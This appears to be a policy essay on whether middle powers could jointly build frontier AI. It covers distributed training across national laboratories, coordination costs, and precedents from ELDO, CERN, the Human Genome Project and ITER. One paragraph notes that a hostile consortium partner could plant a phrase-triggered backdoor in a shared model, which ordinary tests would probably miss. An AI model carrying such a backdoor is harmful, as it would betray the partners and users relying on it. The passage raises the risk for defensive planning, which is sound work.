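Some results were encouraging for a loose partnership. When one partner dropped off the network, the other continued training with the latest update it had received, and no site waited for another beyond a fixed limit. A power cut in one country, or a minister's order to disconnect, therefore need not stop everyone else's work.

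In one experiment, the partners kept the total amount of training the same but merged the weights half as often, and the result was about a third worse. This effect is much larger than DiLoCo's record would suggest. One possible explanation is that Indian and Australian institutions have very different data, whereas researchers who test these methods often divide one dataset among their machines. With such different data, the copies of the model would drift further apart between merges, and more of their changes would cancel out. If so, the partners with the most distinctive data, whom Tapestry most wants to attract, would also lose the most from training at a distance.

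The second problem was unequal equipment. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. Its copy of the model therefore had little chance to learn from Australian data, and for much of the run the Indian site was close to training alone.

Another adverse finding concerned culture rather than distance. Teams continued pre-training a model on material from particular cultures, hoping that it would behave in ways that suited people from those cultures. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. The AI Alliance lists this result under what did not work, but its press release a month later said only that teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" for India and Vietnam. The finding matters because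 partners are supposed to join Tapestry partly to get models that fit their own societies.

How often to merge, and what to do when one site is much faster, are still open research questions. The AI Alliance put both on the agenda for Milestone One, planned for September to November 2026. Its own experiments suggest that more than coordination remains to be worked out, although it also argues that "the science is ready" and that only coordination is left.

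The partners are also small. BharatGen has access to 1,400 AI chips and has used them to train a 17-billion-weight model, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. Twenty partners of that size would have 28,000 chips between them, less than 1% of the 3 million in Leicht's plan. Low-communication training would let them use those chips together, but a frontier run would need far more chips.

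### Problems that a faster link does not solve

Suppose one laboratory's machines are three times as fast as another's. If the fast site waits for the slow one, its chips are idle for two-thirds of the time. If it carries on, it soon has to merge changes that the slow site made to an old version of the model. Engineers could give the fast site three times as many steps in each round, but then its data would have more influence on the result. A country with few chips might reasonably object that its language was counting for less, and the countries could easily end up in a political dispute over how many steps each site runs.

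A model trained on private data may memorise some of it, even if the data never leaves the place where it is held. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) compares Tapestry with the way phones learn to recognise faces. A company sends a model to millions of phones, each phone trains it on its owner's photographs, and only the changes to the model go back. A consortium instead has a few dozen large sites, with different hardware and many more local training steps between merges, but the photographs or hospital records stay where they are in both cases. To reduce the risk of memorisation, engineers can limit how much any single example affects the model and add random noise, a technique called differential privacy, though too much noise makes the model worse.

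Faulty and hostile updates may be the hardest problem for partners who do not fully trust one another. A site with damaged chips or badly cleaned data can send harmful changes by accident, and averaging passes them to everybody. A hostile site could try to train the model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, which ordinary tests would probably miss. Investigators inside one company can look at the data behind a suspicious update, but in Tapestry they often can't, because the partners joined on the promise that nobody would see their data.

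Secure aggregation lets the coordinator see only the partners' combined changes, which gives each partner more privacy but makes it harder to trace bad changes to the partner that sent them. The AI Alliance assigns both secure aggregation and the study of possible attacks to Tapestry's security group, although the two tasks conflict.

Pre-training is also only part of what a developer does with its chips. Reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, is easier to spread over several countries than pre-training. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The sites that generate the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, and they don't need to exchange anything with one another.

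According to Epoch AI, generating attempted answers during INTELLECT-2's training took four times as much compute as updating the model's weights. Four-fifths of the computing could therefore be done almost anywhere. Even so, Prime Intellect used a single site to post-train its next model, INTELLECT-3, which was a larger run.

Two laboratories can test different ideas without connecting their machines. But they save money only if they tell each other what they tried and what failed, and if somebody stops them from testing the same thing. Such results are among the trade secrets that laboratories guard most closely. If Leicht is right that most of a developer's chips go to research, a coalition could solve the problem of pre-training one model across distant sites and still waste much of its compute on duplicated experiments.

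### Distance and divided authority

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company spreading a training run over its own data centres and a community training a model over the internet. National laboratories fit neither description well. Like the company, they have large machines and could have fast links, but no one has authority over all of them.

Somebody has to make decisions throughout a training run. If the model suddenly gets worse, the engineers must decide within hours whether to go back to an earlier version, drop some data or carry on. They may also have to change the mix of languages or stop early to save money. A single project with machines in six countries can leave these decisions to one person, but six linked laboratories must vote or agree to obey a coordinator, and any of them can disconnect if it disagrees with a decision.

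The internet runs do not really test this. Many people supplied the machines, but a company such as Prime Intellect designed the run, and contributors who disagreed could leave. Tapestry does have separate institutions, and the AI Alliance describes it as a run "with no single authority". But in the same description it calls for "centralized technical integration", and whoever does that work will have a good deal of authority. At Milestone Zero's scale, participants had little to disagree about, since nobody had a billion-dollar run to save or a product to release.

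Low-communication training removes a large part of linked laboratories' technical disadvantage, but it also helps a single project, which could put a data centre in every member country and still train one model. It therefore weakens the case for putting all the machines in one place much more than the case for a single management.

Three training runs of the same model could measure the cost of distance separately from the cost of divided authority. The first run would use one site. The second would use four sites in different countries under one management. The third would use the same four sites under four independent laboratories, each with its own data rules and linked to the others only by a memorandum. Comparing the first two runs would give the cost of distance, and comparing the last two would give the cost of divided authority.

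With 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, each run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, each run would need about 830,000 chip-hours. At the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues used for their pilot, computing for all three runs would cost less than $4 million. If the independent laboratories together needed less than twice the compute of the single site to reach the same quality, they would save more than half the cost of four separate runs, and a single project would need a better justification than cheaper training. If they needed four times as much, they would save nothing compared with training separately.

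## How much joint work costs

Nobody has run those three tests, so estimates of the cost of divided authority have to come from economic models and from other kinds of joint work, mainly university research and weapons programmes.

### Counting the links

A first estimate simply counts who has to deal with whom. If n laboratories deal with one another in pairs, each has n − 1 partners, and every link has two ends, so the number of links is

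n(n − 1)/2

If n laboratories all deal directly with one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 links between them. If they all deal with a central office instead, there are n links. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, made the first formula famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he used it to help explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

| Laboratories | Links in pairs | Links through a central office |
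|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

A central office removes almost nine in ten of the links among twenty laboratories, but does not reduce the number when there are three or fewer. This favours a single project, though by less than one might infer from the table, because linked laboratories can also set up a secretariat, and the governments that own a single project can still argue in pairs about its budget. Links also take different amounts of work, since two laboratories that merge their software every week have far more to arrange than two that exchange papers once a year.

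Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when investigators divided up responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge with one another. Those with more universities did less of this, which explained part of the shortfall. In an earlier study of 62 projects, the same researchers had found that adding universities did more harm than adding academic disciplines, so the trouble seems to come more from working across institutions than from differences in expertise.

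These are correlations, and they rely largely on the researchers' own accounts. The hardest projects may also have needed the most universities. But a multi-university project resembles linked laboratories because each participant has a separate employer with its own priorities, and part of the loss came from coordination work that nobody did. A coalition could pay project managers to do that work, spending more on salaries to avoid weaker results.

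### Sharing results without sharing budgets

Linked laboratories may also spend less on research than they would alone, because each hopes to use what the others discover. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) models this with firms that do research to lower their production costs and then compete to sell a product.

Each firm first chooses how much research to do. Its costs fall with its own research and with a fraction, β, of everyone else's, because some results leak out. The firms can agree to share all their results, which raises β to 1. They can also agree to set their research budgets jointly to maximize their combined profit. They can do either, both or neither.

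In the simplest version, n identical firms sell the same product and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. One can then calculate how strongly each arrangement rewards a little extra research. The figures in the last column are for four firms and a leak of one quarter, scaled so that the weakest incentive is 1.

| Arrangement | Nearest AI equivalent | Incentive | Four firms, β = ¼ |
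|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, separate results | National champions | n − (n − 1)β | 3.25 |
| Joint budgets, separate results | None of the main proposals | 1 + (n − 1)β | 1.75 |
| Separate budgets, shared results | Linked laboratories | 1 | 1 |
| Joint budgets, shared results | Single multinational project | n | 4 |

Technical progress follows the same order. Sharing results and setting budgets jointly gives the most progress and the lowest prices. Sharing results with separate budgets gives the least progress, even less than no cooperation. The two middle arrangements, no cooperation and joint budgets without shared results, swap places if more than half of each firm's results leak.

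A firm that works alone does research partly to get ahead of its rivals. Once it has promised to share all its results with them, it can't get ahead this way, and it still ignores the value of its work to them, so it cuts its research. If the firms set their research budgets together, they count the benefit to every member, and sharing makes each result useful to all n firms.

This result counts against linked laboratories only if their members are rivals. If Japan's laboratory served Japanese customers and India's served Indian ones, neither would lose anything when the other improved. In the model, each would then reach the same level of technology as it would have alone, but pay less for it because it could use the other's results. The result applies more to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, which could be selling to the same banks. Most linked laboratories would also share much less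 than everything, which puts them between the first row and the third.

The model assumes that cooperating costs nothing, that firms agree immediately, and that none ever leaves. It also assumes that more research always produces better technology, so running parallel projects in case one fails has no benefit. Even under these assumptions, a single joint venture is not always best. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) found circumstances in which several rival ventures would lead to lower prices than one, and in those cases the best number was two.

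### The square-root rule

Weapons programmes can put a number on some of what the model omits. They resemble frontier AI in being expensive and politically sensitive, and governments have often had to choose between developing a weapon alone and developing it with allies. Defence economists have a rule of thumb for the difference. If one country could develop an aircraft for C, then n countries working together will spend

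√n × C

Two partners would together spend 41% more than one country working alone, and four would together spend twice as much as one country. Each of the four would pay half the price of a national programme.

The origin of the rule is obscure. Studies have repeated it as a rule of thumb, and no theory seems to predict a square root instead of some other curve. The causes of the extra cost are clearer. Keith Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, blames work-sharing and the duplication of procurement and management organisations. According to Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending*, each partner wants a share of the advanced technology and may also want its own flight-test centre and assembly line.

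The best public figures come from *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's National Audit Office. It gives five cases in which officials had estimated the cost of both a joint and a national programme.

| Programme | Partners | Joint development cost, as % of national | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
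| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The estimates fit the rule very closely, perhaps suspiciously so. They date from when the projects were approved and may differ from the final costs, and nobody can check what a national aircraft would have cost when Britain never built it. If officials used the rule to produce any of the estimates, the match is partly circular. Five cases would also be too few to establish a curve, even if the estimates were reliable.

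The auditors also asked why joint development programmes had gone over budget. Project managers attributed £145 million of a net £1.3 billion overrun to cooperation. (The report gives this as 2%, but the two figures give 11%.) Of the £145 million, £100 million came from redefining the Eurofighter's requirements after Germany became worried about the cost. So although cooperation made the programmes more expensive from the start, it was not the main reason they went over budget.

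Other evidence is less favourable. The Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* cites a 1999 McKinsey review that found cost overruns were 30% higher on transnational projects than on comparable national ones. The 30% applies to the overrun rather than the total cost, so if a national project ran 20% over budget, a comparable transnational one would run 26% over.

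A joint AI project might cost less than the square-root rule predicts. Much of the premium in weapons programmes comes from fair return, the requirement that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to its payments. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008) cites estimates that fair return can add between 33% and 100% to a programme's cost. The square-root rule predicts a total premium of 41% to 100% for two to four partners. A project that bought from the best supplier in any country might avoid a large part of that premium. AI also has no equivalent of the second assembly line, because copying a file of weights costs next to nothing.

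#### Where the time goes

Delay may be a bigger problem than money. The National Audit Office found that 36 joint programmes were running an average of 28 months late, and that cooperation caused 11 of those months. The price of a leading training run is rising 2.4-fold a year, so starting 11 months late would multiply a coalition's bill by 2.2. Under the square-root rule, that delay would cost four partners slightly more than all their other coordination problems combined.

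Whether each extra partner slows a programme is much less clear. In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, Hartley and Braddon (2014) found no evidence that development took longer with more countries, either in a regression on a small sample or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. They acknowledge that poor data made this hard to test. Heuninckx reports that once a phase of development is under way, joint programmes fall behind schedule little more than national ones, if at all, and that the difficulty of the technology matters more. He finds that the serious delays come before launch and between phases, when governments have to agree on requirements, money and the division of work.

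The auditors' cases show the same pattern. Seven programmes lost a total of 110 months waiting for partners to approve or fund the next phase. The Eurofighter countries took a year to agree on how the aircraft should perform, and another three to decide which parts could use existing designs. Two other programmes, for a frigate and an air-to-air missile, set aside no time for reaching such agreements and collapsed when the partners found out how much they disagreed. A study of development times can easily miss projects that end this early.

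For AI, this suggests that governments should approve money for several generations of models at once. Negotiating separately for each model would mean repeating the slowest part of the process every year or two.

### When linked programmes are cheaper

The square-root rule allows a rough comparison of the two arrangements. Suppose one national programme costs 10. Four separate programmes then cost 40, and a joint one costs 20 under the rule. Linking the four programmes would have to save more than half of their combined cost to make them cheaper than the joint one.

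For any number of countries, linked programmes are cheaper in total if

n × C × (1 − s) < √n × C

Dividing both sides by n × C and rearranging gives

s > 1 − 1/√n

| Countries | Separate programmes | Joint programme | Linked programmes must save more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 14.1 | 29% |
| 3 | 30 | 17.3 | 42% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 31.6 | 68% |
| 20 | 200 | 44.7 | 78% |

Linking therefore makes most financial sense for two or three countries. The threshold also depends on the joint project's cost. If four countries could run one for 13 instead of 20, linked programmes would have to cut their costs by more than two-thirds to be cheaper. If politics raised the joint project's cost to 30, a cut of just over a quarter would be enough.

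Low-communication training could provide much of the required saving. By the earlier estimate, four laboratories that shared one training run would spend two-thirds less than if each did its own. But this would halve the total budget only if training runs made up about three-quarters of it, and Leicht expects most of the chips to be used for research.

The British defence ministry's research programmes suggest how much looser exchanges can save. In 1998–99 the ministry spent about £42 million, or 7% of its research budget, on joint research with other countries, and valued the technology it received at about £200 million. It also swapped papers and held discussions with allies, which cost very little, and valued what it learned at £280 million a year. According to the National Audit Office, these exchanges were quick to arrange, while joint research programmes took a long time to set up.

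The £280 million equals nearly half of the ministry's research budget, which would be close to the saving that four linked programmes need. But it probably far overstates the money saved. The figure comes from the subjective judgement of the ministry's own experts, and most of the information was background knowledge that Britain might never have paid to produce. The exchanges also covered research, while most of a weapon's cost comes later. Still, the exchanges suggest that the first, loosest forms of cooperation can be very good value.

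#### Four models or one

If four linked programmes save 40%, they cost 6 each, or 24 in total. That is a fifth more than the joint project, but it yields four models instead of one. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a coalition whose members want models for different languages and different laws. If all four want the same general assistant, the extra models are worth little except as insurance. Linked laboratories that share a single training run lose the advantage of having several models.

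The comparison also assumes that a programme costing 10 is large enough. For a coalition that wants to reach the frontier, the square-root rule is more useful for working out how much development a fixed sum will buy. Four countries that pool budgets of 10 each have 40 to spend, but half goes on the cost of working together, so they get what a single country would have got for 20. Pooling n equal budgets buys √n times as much development as one budget would, so nine countries would only triple what each could do alone.

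That may still be the difference between having a useful model and not having one. Heuninckx makes a similar point about fighter aircraft. Most European states can't afford to develop them alone, and have no influence over their design if they buy them from the United States. A country in that position will accept a large premium for joint development. But adding up the chips and budgets of ten middle powers is likely to overstate what they could build together.

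### What AI consortia have managed

Supporters of cooperation often cite the number of existing AI partnerships, which shows that institutions are willing to work together but not how much joint work costs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, mentions the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from around the world, and a project on distributed training between France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol.

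The best-known finished example is BigScience, a year-long research workshop that Hugging Face organised from 2021 with French public research bodies. More than a thousand researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. They produced BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that could write in 46 human and 13 programming languages. Training ran from March to July 2022 on 384 chips of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, with a computing grant worth about €3 million.

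BigScience was an early success for open cooperation, and it was not especially slow. Meta, working alone, had released OPT, an English-centred model of almost the same size, only two months before BigScience released BLOOM. But most of BigScience's thousand participants worked in groups on data, evaluation, licensing and ethics, while a small engineering team handled the training at one site. BLOOM therefore combined pre-training run as a single project with a very large network for the other work.

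The grant also leaves out most of the labour. Assuming two weeks of work from each of a thousand people, the total is about 40 years, or $4 million at $100,000 a year, which is more than the computing cost. Volunteers who want to learn how large models work may accept working unpaid, but governments would have to pay for this time.

#### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is closer to what a coalition of governments might set up. This three-year project to build open models for Europe's languages launched on 3 February 2025, according to OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM News & articles*. Its budget is €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*, its 20 partners are research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates them, and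 the company AMD Silo AI co-leads the project.

The project's twenty partners form 190 possible pairs, and each partner has less than €2 million on average. At the launch, Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that such a sprawling consortium could be as focused as a small private team. A central coordinator reduces the number of links to manage, but the partners still employ their own staff.

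The OpenEuroLLM consortium got its main supply of computing ten months after it began. In December 2025 it announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers: LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). This is around nine times as many GPU-hours as BLOOM's training used, and would be worth about $15 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The consortium planned to use them mainly to prepare its flagship models for all the EU's official languages.

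The results after the first year were modest. In March 2026 OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported that it had helped to release small reference models, with 2 billion weights each, for comparing languages. It had also trained models of the same size on 4 trillion tokens to find out how much of each language to include in the training data. This is sensible preparation, since finding a mistake in the mixture takes much less compute with a small model than with a large one. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* gives 31 July 2026, halfway through the project, as the date for the first release of the main models and their training text.

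Others moved faster, though they had easier or narrower jobs. Switzerland had released its first Apertus models by September 2025. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released its own open model for the EU's 24 official languages. The department built on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, so it did not have to pre-train one (Slator, 2026). Another European project, EuroLLM, has produced a model with 22 billion weights. In the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*, André Martins of the Técnico engineering school in Lisbon calls it proof of what open collaboration can do.

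This is weak evidence against large consortia. OpenEuroLLM's budget is tiny by industry standards, and a company with the same money might also have started with small models. EuroLLM is also a joint project. The stronger criticism is that European public bodies have paid for several models that serve many of the same languages, so the projects still duplicate each other's work, which pooling was supposed to stop.

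### Getting a better estimate

No study has measured a coordination premium for AI. Existing projects could produce a first estimate cheaply if funders asked them to keep better records. Each partner would record the staff time it spent on negotiating, on making its work compatible with that of others, and on redoing work that was not compatible. The projects would also record the computing they used, including failed runs, and the number of days between the report of a problem and a decision on how to handle it.

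Funders could then put Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM through the same tests and compare what each had spent to reach a given score. Three projects would be weak evidence, because they also differ in languages, data and staff. A funder with money for 24 small models could learn more by randomly assigning teams to work alone, in pairs or in groups of six, with the same total budget for each model. At €500,000 a model, the experiment would cost €12 million, about a third of OpenEuroLLM's budget. It would show whether costs rise with the square root of the number of partners, faster than that, or hardly at all, but not how ministers behave when a project involves billions of euros.

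## What joint research facilities show about authority

Ministers have already been in that position in joint projects on rockets, particle detectors and a fusion reactor. Historians and auditors have recorded much of what went wrong. Comparing who could settle technical disputes in each project, and what happened as a result, is more useful than counting successes and failures, because the projects differ too much for a simple count to mean anything.

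### A rocket in three national stages

In the early 1960s seven countries agreed to build a satellite launcher called Europa through a new body, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). Each supplied a part.

| Country | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Britain | First stage, converted from the Blue Streak missile |
| France | Second stage, Coralie |
| West Germany | Third stage |
| Italy | Test satellite |
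| Belgium | Guidance station in northern Australia |
| Netherlands | Radio links for sending flight data to the ground |
| Australia | Launch site at Woomera |

ELDO worked more like linked national laboratories than a single multinational project, even though it had a treaty, a council and a secretariat. Each government managed its own part of the rocket and placed contracts with its own firms, as Krige and Russo explain in *Reflections on Europe in Space* (1994). They cite an eyewitness who saw the stages arrive separately at the launch site in 1971, each with a national team that had written its own computer programs to monitor that stage.

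In December 1961 the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, one of the founders of CERN, warned that it would be hard to match three rocket stages and a satellite from four countries. He thought governments had agreed to the plan as a political bargain, without a sound technical basis. But other experts supported the plan, and Krige and Russo argue against the usual story that politicians simply ignored the engineers.

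A 1965 dispute over the Europa rocket showed how little anyone could decide on technical grounds. By then American satellites were relaying television across the Atlantic, and Europa was too weak to put a useful communications satellite into a high orbit. France proposed stopping work on both upper stages and going straight to a more powerful rocket. A working group found that this would save at most 130 million units of account (about $130 million) and leave several countries' teams with little to do for three to five years (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*).

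Most of the group preferred to drop the French second stage. This would have saved about 50 million and produced a two-stage rocket slightly better than the successful American Thor Delta. The French members refused because their firms would have lost work and France would have had no important part in the first orbital flights. Ministers kept all three stages. Choosing the rocket's design had come to mean choosing which country to leave out, although the ministers may have been right to keep all three stages.

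In 1961 governments expected to spend £70 million on the rocket program, but by July 1966 they had accepted a total of about £225 million, which included an upgrade to the rocket. Britain threatened to leave that year and stayed after its partners cut its share of the costs from 39% to 27%. Under the same settlement, the secretariat gained project directors and an industrial group to fit the parts together.

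The British first stage flew well in its early tests, but the upper stages caused more trouble. The French second stage failed on two successive flights, according to the space-history website Galactic Journey. In November 1971 an improved version, Europa II, took off from French Guiana and flew normally for 130 seconds. Then its guidance computer stopped, and about 20 seconds later the rocket broke up. No Europa rocket ever put a satellite into orbit.

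ELDO's council asked a French general, Robert Aubinière, to investigate the rocket and its management. In his report, which Krige and Russo summarise, he blamed the secretariat's weak technical authority, which went back to the founders' demand that national agencies place the contracts. The lack of clear responsibilities within the secretariat made this worse. Contractors saw its staff as bureaucrats rather than engineers whose instructions they had to follow. In the third stage, one firm had made the upper part of the electrical system and another the lower part, and nobody had taken responsibility for the connection between them. The wiring there broke elementary rules about keeping signals and power supplies apart. The investigators thought such simple faults had probably stopped the computer.

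Both of those firms were German, as was the company in charge of the stage, so the worst fault the inquiry found was inside one country's contribution. Dividing the rocket among nations had left ELDO with nobody who had enough authority to inspect the interfaces between firms' work, even when the firms were from the same country.

Aubinière thought Europa II could still succeed. He estimated that it needed another 21–27 million units of account, about 18 months, and a secretariat with the power to impose its decisions on contractors. But governments cancelled it in April 1973, when the next rocket was already on its way to Guiana. Krige and Russo caution that technical failure was only one reason for the cancellation. France wanted to lead a launcher programme of its own, and the United States had dropped a joint spacecraft project that ELDO was to have worked on.

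### What changed with Ariane

In December 1972, France proposed to its partners that it would pay for most of a new launcher, later called Ariane, and accept the risks of developing it. In return, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*, it insisted on being lead contractor.

| | Europa | Ariane |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution at the start | Britain, 39% | France, 62.5% |
| Who directed the work | A secretariat with little technical authority | The French space agency, CNES |
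| Who chose the contractors | Each government, for its own part | A French lead contractor, on cost, schedule and quality |

Airbus' *Europe enters the Space Age* makes the same connection, noting that nobody had been fully in control of Europa and that France was determined to avoid this with Ariane. The first Ariane lifted off successfully on 24 December 1979 (CNES, *Ariane turns 25*, 2005), and later versions had a long commercial career.

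Ariane had advantages over Europa besides central authority. CNES had been building rockets since the 1960s, and its engineers had learned from Europa's failures. They took the design of Ariane's first stage from Europa III, ELDO's planned but unbuilt successor, and based the second stage on the first to avoid developing another engine. A French-led Europa in 1962 might still have failed. France also obtained its authority by paying for it, an arrangement that would be difficult to reproduce in a coalition where five countries each contribute a fifth of the money.

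The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which launched scientific satellites in the same decade and included many of the same countries, is a better comparison. It also divided the work. University and national teams built the instruments at home with their own governments' money, but ESRO's engineers coordinated those teams and supervised how every instrument was fitted into one spacecraft. ESRO had considerable success while ELDO was losing rockets.

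The comparison favours national teams with a central body responsible for the interfaces between their work. It also makes ESRO look better than it should, because ESRO bought its launches from the Americans and had an easier job to divide. A satellite's other instruments can usually keep working when one fails, but a rocket is lost if one stage fails.

In 1975 ten governments signed the convention of the European Space Agency (ESA), which took over the work of both organisations. All members had to pay for ESA's science programme, but they could choose which other programmes to join. Governments with no interest in launchers therefore had less reason to obstruct the Ariane launcher, and one that cared a great deal about it could pay more and take the lead. ESA still had to spread contracts among the paying countries, which limited the lead contractor's freedom.

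### CERN's accelerator and its detectors

CERN is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory, but it contains two different arrangements. A treaty organisation owns and runs the accelerators, which collide particles at high speed. Separate collaborations of universities and laboratories build the detectors, which record the collisions.

CERN, the accelerator laboratory, has the clearer line of command. Each member state sends two delegates to its council but has one vote, and Chatham House reports that a simple majority decides. The council approves the programme and the budget, and a director-general and permanent staff make the technical decisions. When the cost of CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, rose sharply in 2001, the management could cut other research and spread the payments over more years. A linked group of national laboratories would have had to ask each member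 to make such changes.

For the detectors, hundreds of institutes work under memoranda of understanding that do not bind them in law. The two largest collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, each involve thousands of scientists. Building a detector goes roughly like this:

1. A group of institutes proposes a design, and a committee of outside scientists at CERN reviews it.
2. The group writes a detailed technical description of every part, including its size, power supply, cooling and connections.
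3. A memorandum lists which institute will deliver which part, and what each part is worth. The institute's own national funder pays for it.
4. Institutes build and test their parts at home, while a coordination team at CERN keeps track of changes and checks that everything will fit.
5. The team assembles the detector at CERN, where the host laboratory is responsible for safety.

The institutes vote on the collaboration's rules and elect a spokesperson to lead it. Representatives of the funders meet regularly with CERN's management to review spending and missing contributions. A university that let its partners down would not expect to be sued, but it could lose its standing in the field and its share in the results. That threat is strong because there is only one LHC and physicists cannot do the same work elsewhere.

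Contributions in kind can still go wrong under a strong host. In March 2007, a group of magnets that the American laboratory Fermilab had designed for the LHC broke their supports during a pressure test in the tunnel. The engineers had left an uneven force out of their calculations, and several reviews had missed the mistake. CERN owned the machine and could stop the work until the two laboratories had agreed on a repair. Even though the magnets came from a partner with an excellent reputation, the assembled system still had to be tested.

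ATLAS and CMS also show how duplicating work can be useful. Physicists deliberately gave the two detectors different designs, so when both found the Higgs boson in 2012, each result made the other more credible. People who favor several AI laboratories over one want something similar, but both detectors depended on one accelerator that no single institute could have afforded.

CERN's memoranda are therefore weak evidence that informal agreements alone are enough. They build on a treaty organisation that has a site, a budget and its own engineers. Seifert, in an informal history, counts almost four and a half years from the December 1949 proposal to create the organisation to the last ratification by a founder.

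### Twenty centres and one genome

The Human Genome Project is the best precedent for linked laboratories, because it succeeded without a treaty, a common employer or a single site. It began in 1990 to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China eventually took part in the sequencing. The main funders were the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US Department of Energy and Britain's Wellcome Trust, a medical charity.

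The genome was easy to divide once the scientists had a map of it. They cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of between 100,000 and 200,000 letters, worked out roughly where each piece belonged, and assigned chromosomes or parts of them to different centres. France's Genoscope took chromosome 14, for example. Japanese and German centres sequenced most of chromosome 21, and Chinese scientists took a region of chromosome 3 that made up about 1% of the genome. Each centre broke its own pieces into much smaller fragments, read them by machine and used a computer to put them back in order, so a mistake in one chromosome did not affect the others.

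In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that centres should release new stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours. The centres would put everything in the public domain without waiting for a journal article. They also agreed to register the regions they planned to sequence so that others could avoid them. The daily data showed whether a centre was sequencing the regions it had claimed.

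Rapid release also made quality easier to check. The project set a target of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and the NIH had centres check samples of one another's work. A centre that could not keep up in speed or quality risked losing money in the next round of grants.

This kind of sharing avoided the problem in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, where rival firms that share all their results do less research. Most of the genome centres were funded by grants and did not sell the sequence, so they lost little when another centre used it. Competing AI companies would lose more by sharing their results.

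The Bermuda rule was informal, but its backers had a great deal of power. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, found that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. The two funders could not give orders to other governments, but they could continue without those governments' laboratories. Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned data rules that conflicted with the Bermuda rule, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

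#### Celera and the five large centres

Competition then made the project more concentrated. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and an American instrument maker announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. It planned to break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer, without first mapping the large pieces. Celera could download the public project's data every day, but the public centres could not freely use Celera's.

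Within days the Wellcome Trust increased its support for Britain's Sanger Centre so that it could sequence a third of the genome. The funders soon brought the date for a rough draft forward to the spring of 2000 and concentrated their money on the fastest centres. Five of these, Sanger and four in the United States, produced most of the sequence, and their leaders talked every week. The public project and Celera announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project declared its work complete in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan, although some repetitive regions were not sequenced until almost two decades later.

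The linked laboratories were quick partly because they became less equal. A centre with a small region could still make a useful contribution, but two rich funders and five large centres determined how fast the work went. If ten middle powers each insisted on an equal part, they would copy the project's division of labour without the concentrated funding it depended on.

Celera's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the project's own organisation. By 1998 the centres already had their map, their data rule and much of their equipment. The race probably made them publish a draft sooner, but it might have helped much less if they had still been arguing about how to divide the work.

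### ITER: one treaty, seven suppliers

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed a treaty in 2006 that set up one organisation to assemble it. But the members make most of their contributions in kind, and each has a domestic agency that orders parts from its own suppliers. The central organisation is therefore responsible for the reactor but does not buy most of its parts.

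ITER's vacuum vessel, for example, is a hollow steel ring that will surround the hot fuel. Members originally assigned seven of its nine sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. According to *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, the manufacturers used different techniques and allowed different margins of error. Each also had to make trial pieces and prove its methods, so ITER paid for some of the same work twice. A change to one component led to changes in others, and the constant correspondence between ITER, its members and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros.

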